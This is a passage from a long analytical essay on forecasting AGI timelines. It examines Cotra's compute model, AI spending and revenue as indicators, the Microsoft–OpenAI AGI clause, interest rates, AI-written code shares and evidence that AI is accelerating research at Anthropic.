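Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve came mostly from one paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured how much compute image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. A program from 2019 needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers had been able to work directly on a narrow, well-defined test for image recognition but couldn't do so for a machine that didn't exist yet. Her argument was sensible, but later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than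 on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

Some critics had noticed the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that an elaborate model could depend on one or two shaky guesses, such as the figure for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered important growth rates as single values rather than ranges.

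In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model and got a forecast of 2030. Alexander takes some comfort in this because correcting a couple of figures was enough to fix the forecast. But the corrected forecast agrees with what many forecasters now believe, and nobody can yet check it against what actually happens.

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten had a less flattering explanation of the error. The reader suspected that social pressure had more or less settled the date in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithm figure had been right. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose the figure because she had only one suitable study, and that even a generous reading of it would have given too late a date. The reader answered that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she made about five changes, none of which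 simply raised the figure for algorithms. Those changes show that a reasonable person could have got an earlier date from the same model, though they don't prove the reader's theory.

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He distrusted the anchors and expected somebody to find a new method whose effect no efficiency figure could capture. An inventor could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and a trend in the cost of engines would not have predicted the change. He also argued that if existing methods would produce AGI only in the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones, so AGI would probably come sooner.

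Alexander says nobody had found such a new approach by 2026. The closest was the move to longer reasoning around 2024, which he considers too small to count. Yudkowsky's preference for an earlier date looks better than Cotra's forecast so far, but mainly because the old approach improved faster than she expected. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to anyone who divides a compute requirement by a growth rate today.

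### What companies spend now

GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than a thousand times as many. The leading companies rarely publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them from chips, electricity and hints. In the Epoch data that Crox used, the compute available for training grows about 3.6-fold a year. Compute growth from hardware and spending alone has therefore matched the growth Cotra expected in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms.

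Capital spending, the money spent on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is easier to find because public companies report it. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned spending for the year is 77% above their 2025 total. The planned $725 billion is more than 700 times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing over a decade, before adjusting for inflation. But most of it doesn't go on training runs. The same data centres are also used to run search engines, store companies' files and answer customers' questions, so nobody can convert the total into training compute.

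Companies without their own data centres rent them. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company has committed to spend more than $500 billion with six partners over a decade, including about $114.5 billion with Google and at least $110 billion with Amazon. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts the commitments at about $800 billion.

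Anthropic will owe much of this money whether or not it uses the computers. Being wrong would be ruinous, so the contracts are better evidence of what its executives believe than anything they say in interviews. But they may believe only that demand for coding assistants will keep growing, which would justify the contracts without AGI.

The confidence of Anthropic's suppliers is not separate evidence, because some of the money they invest in Anthropic will come back to them as payments for computing. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. An observer who counts Amazon's investment, Anthropic's order and Amazon's new data centre as three signs of confidence is partly counting the same money three times.

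### Cases where money and rank diverged

Spending on compute is an imperfect guide to which project is closest to AGI, because a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI used a very large pretraining run for GPT-4.5, but for GPT-5 it got more out of extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, since a company that finds a better method can usually apply it with more compute later.

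The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a clearer case. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek used less than a tenth of that compute, and in its own tests its model did better on most benchmarks. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, five months of progress would cut it only about 1.6-fold. Most of the rest of the reduction must come from DeepSeek's choices, above all a design that activates only a small part of the network for each token.

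DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, which alarmed investors in American AI companies. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek could also build on methods that richer companies had paid to discover, so the figure is a less useful guide to what it costs to develop a capability first.

Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion. Anthropic's operating costs that year were about $12.6 billion, calculated by adding its revenue to the operating loss reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Yet Anthropic's models were among the strongest available in 2025, while Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers. The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat more efficient than it was, because Meta also has social networks and an advertising business to run, and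 because Anthropic rents computers bought with other companies' capital spending.

Money still matters, because a laboratory with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would struggle to catch up whatever its design. But among companies that can all afford to spend billions, the amount each spends seems to be a poor guide to which is closest to AGI. Total spending is more useful for answering Cotra's question of when anyone would reach AGI than for deciding which team to fund.

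### Revenue, and who vouches for it

Customers pay for a coding assistant because it saves them work or because they hope it will, whether or not they believe in AGI. Revenue is therefore closer than spending to evidence of what the systems can do.

The figures in the news are mostly run rates. *An update on AI's most important number*, an article by Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) for Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The two companies' combined run rate had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year. In September, the Axios article *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in a few weeks would be extraordinary even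 for this industry, so the two figures may measure slightly different things.

Combined revenue figures also hide a difference in how the companies count sales. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic books $100 as revenue and OpenAI books $80. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from this difference.

Anthropic's filing is a firmer source, because American law makes a company liable for material errors in it. Financial Express gives these figures:

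| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $42.0 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion |

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was half its December run rate, which is consistent with its fast growth. A run rate scales recent sales up to a full year, so when a company is growing tenfold, its run rate is far above what it has earned. If Anthropic's run rate had grown at a constant percentage rate from $9 billion to $65 billion over the first seven months of 2026, its first-half revenue would have been about $12 billion. It booked $16.3 billion, so the press reports do not look inflated, at least for Anthropic.

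### From revenue to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, started using revenue as a formal anchor in its August 2026 update. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is well short of AGI, but the group expects it to speed up progress towards later milestones.

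The forecasters relate the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They guess how much the leading company will be earning when it has an Automated Coder, find the corresponding index score, and use their model of compute and algorithms to estimate when a system will reach that score. Using the index instead of extrapolating revenue over time lets them account for factors such as a slowdown in building data centres.

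The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth. The forecasters thought this would soon slow, so they used five- to sevenfold growth instead.

If the leading company has a revenue run rate of $60 billion and the milestone corresponds to $600 billion (an invented threshold), it would get there in 1.2 to 1.4 years at five- to sevenfold annual growth. A $6 trillion threshold would take twice as long to reach. A tenfold error in the threshold therefore matters surprisingly little, as in Cotra's model, as long as growth stays that fast. If growth falls to threefold a year, each further factor of ten takes 2.1 years.

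*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* extrapolated AI revenue to estimate when AGI would arrive. Starting from about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters called this method somewhat silly, since every fast-growing technology industry so far has levelled off and they didn't know what revenue would count as AGI. They still gave it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the same group, mentioned Anthropic's continuing tenfold growth when explaining why its forecast dates had moved closer.

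The August update used three methods, based on revenue, the length of coding tasks that AI can do, and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which made one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method feeds the same model of how effective compute will grow, and an error in that model would shift all three dates together. The forecasters also chose many of the inputs by judgement, and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed.

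Revenue can also grow faster than ability. The *AI 2027* forecasters have compared their scenario with what happened. According to an account of their results quoted by a commenter on Second Thoughts, revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, but the speed-up in AI research was at only 17%. The second figure is low partly because the forecasters later decided they had set the starting point too high. Even so, someone who tracked only revenue would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule.

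Revenue grows when models improve, but also when more people adopt existing models, according to You and Bye. They think revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while if progress stopped tomorrow. The surge in early 2026 may also be a one-off, caused by coding agents becoming good enough to be worth paying for at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a similar surge after ChatGPT appeared, when its revenue grew more than tenfold before growth slowed to threefold.

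A year of fast growth is therefore weak evidence that AGI is near. Several more would be better evidence, because any one product eventually runs out of new customers. If the leading companies kept tripling their revenue each year, it would match the size of the whole economy in about six years, and You and Bye point out that growth must either slow before then or transform the economy. A funder who waits to see which happens will learn a lot but miss the chance to invest early.

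### When $100 billion of profit meant AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a practical reason to quantify AGI, because the contract for Microsoft's first investment in 2019 gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the 36-page agreement public. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

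That definition is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most", and whether a system that needs frequent correction has outperformed humans. According to Fortune (2025), only OpenAI could make that decision, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would make it too early.

A later agreement, from 2023, added a financial condition. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to a December 2024 report by the technology publication The Information. Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

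The sum was based on what investors were entitled to, not on a theory of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested. The condition made sense for Microsoft because it would keep its rights until it had been able to make its money back.

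Profit of $100 billion can be a misleading test of AGI, because a company could reach it without AGI or have AGI and fall short. Google's parent company made about that much in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and nobody took its profits as proof of general intelligence. A company with AGI might earn very little if rivals had it too and competition pushed prices down to the cost of electricity. The words "ability to generate" made the test even less reliable, because OpenAI could have argued that a system qualified before it had earned anything. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

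In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, and Microsoft would keep access to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run to 2032 and include any AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

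The arrangement lasted six months, until the companies signed an amendment in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who was glad to no longer have "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

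The immediate reason for renegotiating was commercial. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which might have breached the old contract. Still, both companies had first-rate lawyers, full access to the technology and billions of dollars at stake. They had tried a verbal definition of AGI, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and they eventually chose fixed dates instead.

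Anthropic's accounts show how unreliable profit is even as a measure of a business. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. But $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on notes that Anthropic had sold to raise money and that investors could exchange for shares. If an investor pays $100 for such a note and the shares triple in value, the company's obligation grows to roughly $300, and it has to record a loss of about $200 although it has paid out no cash. So most of Anthropic's loss arose because investors had become more optimistic. Before such charges, Anthropic lost $693 million on its operations, and by its own adjusted measure it made a profit of $1.6 billion.

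### What investors expect

Investors' optimism can change quickly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October 2026, down from about $2 trillion a week earlier, after the company disclosed some financial details.

The probability of AGI can't be inferred from an AI company's valuation, because nobody knows well enough what the company would be worth without AGI. Suppose a company is valued at $1.5 trillion and would be worth $20 trillion if it built AGI. If it would be worth $1 trillion without AGI, the valuation implies a chance of about 2.6%. If it would be worth only $0.5 trillion, the implied chance is about 5%, and if it would be worth $1.5 trillion as an ordinary software business, the implied chance is zero.

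In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish avoided this problem by looking at interest rates instead of shares. They argued that long-term rates would be high if people expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now and would rather borrow, while people who expect everybody to be dead have no reason to save. With fewer savers and more borrowers, rates rise.

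A standard formula in economics makes the size of the effect clearer:

real interest rate = impatience + σ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

The real rate is the rate after inflation, and σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If σ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, the real rate is 3% when people expect ordinary growth of 2%. It is 31% if they expect AI to raise growth to 30%, and 13% if they expect ordinary growth but a 10% chance of extinction every year. Actual long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% when the three economists wrote. They also showed that across countries, higher expected growth has tended to go with higher real rates. They concluded that investors in general did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years, and that anyone who did was either wrong or could make a lot of money by betting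 against the market.

Critics replied that the bet is less attractive than it sounds. Somebody who bets on rising rates may wait years, and profits only if other investors change their minds before a catastrophe makes the winnings worthless or abundance makes them worth little. The people who take AGI most seriously also own a tiny share of the world's savings. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a good reason to save more, which pushes rates down.

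How much the expectation of early AGI raises interest rates depends heavily on how sure investors are. If they think there is a 10% chance that a thirty-year bond's payout will be worthless to them, because they will be either dead or enormously rich, they will pay about 10% less for the bond. That adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly rate, which ordinary changes in government borrowing can hide. A 50% chance adds about 2.3 points, which would be much harder to miss. Low rates in 2023 were therefore decent evidence that investors as a whole were not confident of early AGI, but they may still have taken the possibility seriously.

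Bond yields were rising again by October 2026, according to Khaleej Times, while investors were selling AI shares because they doubted that data centres would pay for themselves quickly enough. If growing belief in AGI had pushed yields up, investors would probably not have been selling AI shares. Heavy borrowing, including by technology companies to build those data centres, seems the more likely cause.

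Expectations also affect progress directly, because investors pay for much of the compute. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that a collapse in investment would delay AGI by only a year or two, because Google would survive, hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. A reader objected that chip makers would stop building new factories, so the supply of compute would no longer grow exponentially. In the invented example above, closing a thousandfold gap takes 3.2 years if spending doubles yearly and 4.8 years if it stays level. That delay of 1.6 years is within Alexander's range, but the example assumes that spending only stops growing, and in a real collapse it would fall.

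## Code written by AI as a sign of progress

Companies that sell coding agents also use them internally. Google, Anthropic and others now report how much of their new code AI writes, and many people take a rising share as a sign that AGI is getting closer. Lines of code are therefore an indicator of progress again, but now because an AI wrote them. Goertzel, by contrast, intended Webmind's 750,000 lines of Java to be the thinking machine itself. The core of a language model takes only a few hundred lines, so most of what Claude writes at Anthropic must be other software, such as tools for handling data and running experiments.

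This reasoning dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines. Building a language model takes a lot of programming, so an AI that programs well could help build a better one, which would help even more with the next. Anthropic calls the end of this process recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI that can design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that people treat recursive self-improvement as a key indicator of AGI, which it defines as systems that outperform humans on most tasks.

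AI's share of a project's code shows that AI can write code engineers will accept, but it doesn't show how much this speeds up the research.

### What the companies count

All the figures in this table come from the companies themselves.

| Company | AI's share | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | over 25%, later 50%, then 75% | October 2024 to 2026 | New code that AI generates and engineers approve |
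| Microsoft | about 30% | April 2025 | The company's code, by its chief executive's estimate |
| Anthropic | 70–90% | January 2026 | Code across the company, by a spokesperson's estimate |
| Anthropic | over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into production code that the company can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic | 90% or more | Reported in 2026 | All code, including scripts and experiments, by its leaders' estimate |

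The Microsoft figure and Anthropic's January range are from Fortune (2026). The last two rows are from Anthropic, which explains why they differ. The lower figure leaves out experimental code and scripts, which are short programs that somebody may run once and throw away. It may also be slightly too low, because the company can't trace every line, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other automatic tools. (The COCOMO II rules exclude code that a generator program produced, so a strict estimator might have to leave out Claude's lines altogether.)

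AI's share of the code can rise whether engineers write less code or as much as before. Suppose a team of engineers writes 1,000 lines a day. If AI takes over 800 of them, its share is 80% and the engineers type much less. If the engineers keep writing 1,000 lines and AI adds another 4,000, its share is also 80%.

Anthropic's figures look more like the second case. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If 20% of those lines came from sources other than Claude, that 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's daily output in 2024 (8 × 0.2). The actual figure is lower because Claude's share was over 80%, but most of what Claude wrote must have been additional code.

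Some of that code was clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company had long put this work off, and work that gets put off is usually worth less than the work people choose to do first. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and the figure doesn't show how many of the new lines were necessary.

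The share of code written by AI also depends on how willing a company is to use AI. A small accounting software firm could have Claude write 95% of its code, a higher share than Anthropic's, without being any closer to building AGI. Comparing companies by this share is therefore close to useless. A rise within one company is somewhat more informative, because Anthropic's engineers were presumably just as willing to use AI in early 2025, when Claude's share was in the low single digits.

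### Dario Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and essentially all of it by March 2026. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everybody's, his forecast set the date far too early. Besides Microsoft's 30%, Fortune reports that the software company Salesforce gave a similar figure, and that a study in the journal *Science* found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share was lower in other countries. The study appeared in January 2026 and must have used somewhat older code, but a jump from 29% to 90% in the meantime is hard to believe.

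If he meant Anthropic, he was roughly right but probably late. In January 2026, four months after the first deadline, the top of the company's 70–90% range only just reached his figure. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code by then. For the second deadline, his prediction of "essentially all" doesn't match the measured share of just over 80% in May, though it is closer to the leaders' own estimate of 90% or more.

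AGI forecasts are rarely this specific, and Amodei deserves some credit for one that nearly came true at one company. But having AI write 90% of the code did not make AI research many times faster.

### Why ten times faster becomes 1.6 times

Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's work and AI makes it ten times faster. In a 40-hour week, 16 hours of coding shrink to 1.6, but the other 24 hours stay as they are. The week's work now takes 25.6 hours, so the researcher is about 1.6 times faster overall. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

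overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share that stays the same + share that speeds up ÷ its speed-up)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Even a perfect programmer that worked instantly would make the researcher in the example only 1.7 times faster. Once AI coding is close to that limit, improving it further achieves almost nothing, and progress depends on whether AI can take over the rest of the job.

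Producing more code can also add to the rest of the job. Anthropic found that once engineers produced more code, people could not review it fast enough. If four of the 24 other hours went on reviewing code, and the extra code doubled that to eight, the week's work would take 29.6 hours and the overall gain would fall to about 1.35. The company now has Claude check each change before anyone merges it. When the company tested this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website, which is a real help, but somebody still has to catch the others.

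Researchers learn whether an idea works by training models, and writing code faster doesn't shorten a training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If chips limit the number of experiments, faster programming mostly means that more experiments are waiting to run.

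Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, and that big new ideas arrive years apart. It estimates that choosing the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that is right, the last row of the table applies and the limit is around 20. The disagreement is therefore more about how much of research is like coding than about how well AI codes. Measuring the share of working hours now spent choosing a direction may not settle it, because a bad choice can waste months of everyone's effort.

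### What happened when researchers measured it

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial of whether AI speeds up programmers. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

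The trial was small, and its participants had worked on the same projects for years, a situation where AI helps least. The tools have also improved a great deal since. But the gap between belief and measurement was almost 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust every survey in which programmers estimate their own gains.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more programmers. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI and others declined to take part. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find programmers willing to work without it, so this kind of trial may be possible only while the benefit is small.

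In September 2026 Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang looked at how much software programmers finish. They found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Some releases may have become larger or better, but according to an account by MIT Sloan, downloads did not rise to match, so users don't seem to have found the extra work very valuable.

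GitHub's totals are an extreme case of the same thing. Programmers and their tools saved about one billion changes there in 2025. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. This increase does not mean that the world's programmers had become fourteen times as productive.

People's own estimates are lower than that, but still high. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 staff in its research teams, the median person reported about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and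 the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

### Measuring research instead of code

Anthropic accepted that the share of code written by AI was a rough measure, and in September 2026 it introduced a more direct one, the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the index as a way to track how far AI is building the next version of itself. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates the company's research and development tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

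By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, the top level, where an AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

The word "leads" may suggest more than Anthropic means by it. Somebody at Anthropic still chooses the task and supervises it, so Claude is more like a capable junior colleague with a clear assignment than a scientist who runs a laboratory. The effect on speed is also smaller than the word implies. If the percentages measured working time, and people spent no time on the 26% that Claude led, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74), before counting Claude's help with the other 74%.

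Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, to get the ratings. Anthropic used its own models to make the judgements. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the model's ratings were too high in both months, this would affect the index's level more than its trend. But the index could rise without any change in Claude's role if staff talked about Claude more in Slack.

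Anthropic has also tested parts of research separately. For each new model, it provides code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The starting code leaves a lot to improve, so nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times faster.)

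In another experiment, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

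Judging what to try next is closer to what a research leader does. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude compare each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's suggestions won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's won 64% in April 2026. These moments were chosen because the researcher had made a mistake, which made the researcher's choice fairly easy to beat. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that handed all such decisions to the model would correct some mistakes but replace many good choices with worse ones.

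In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The intern does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four- to eight-hour range. OpenAI wants a full AI researcher by March 2028.

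In July OpenAI had also said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI wants the models' help, but it measures the compute used rather than the work produced. The figure also means little without the starting point, since a 100-fold rise could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### An outside check on Anthropic's pace

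Each of these measures tracks part of the work. If AI is speeding up AI research as a whole, models should also improve faster. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites the technical report released with Claude Opus 5.5 that month for an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR published a higher figure in November, after about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. It compared how fast the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen before and after October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for more kinds of error, METR judged overall that the pace was about twice as fast as before, and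 possibly from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The two findings conflict less than they seem. A rate of 1.9 is still below two, and the interval is wide enough that both companies' staff could be seeing the same trend. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The report on another new model, Haiku 5.5, gave a rate of 1.7 without such scores. Still, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

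METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that number very uncertain. If it is right, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI added the other 0.7. Staff told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and that it did little entirely on its own.

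The same staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had claimed a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Both figures could be true, because under Amdahl's law a 12-fold gain on about half of the work would make the whole 1.9 times faster. Overestimation of the kind METR found in 2025 could explain the difference just as well.

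METR gives two reasons its figure might be too high. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the pace could rise further if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

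Outsiders can't check most of this and have to trust METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check and promised the company's own analysis within weeks. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Its report is still the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up a leading laboratory.

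The report also changed some expert opinions. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast underestimated progress in algorithms, now works at METR but was not on the report's team. She concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

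### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A laboratory can double its pace with AI's help and still slow down if its supply of researchers and chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, ask when progress would go on accelerating even then. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they derive a condition for it:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI ability × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1

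They set the first factor at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they estimate that better algorithms that make training 1% more efficient raise the next model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For the process to sustain itself, that gain has to increase research effort by at least 1%, so a full point has to increase it by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

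Nobody has measured the middle factor well. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 is right, each of those points raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. That is well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

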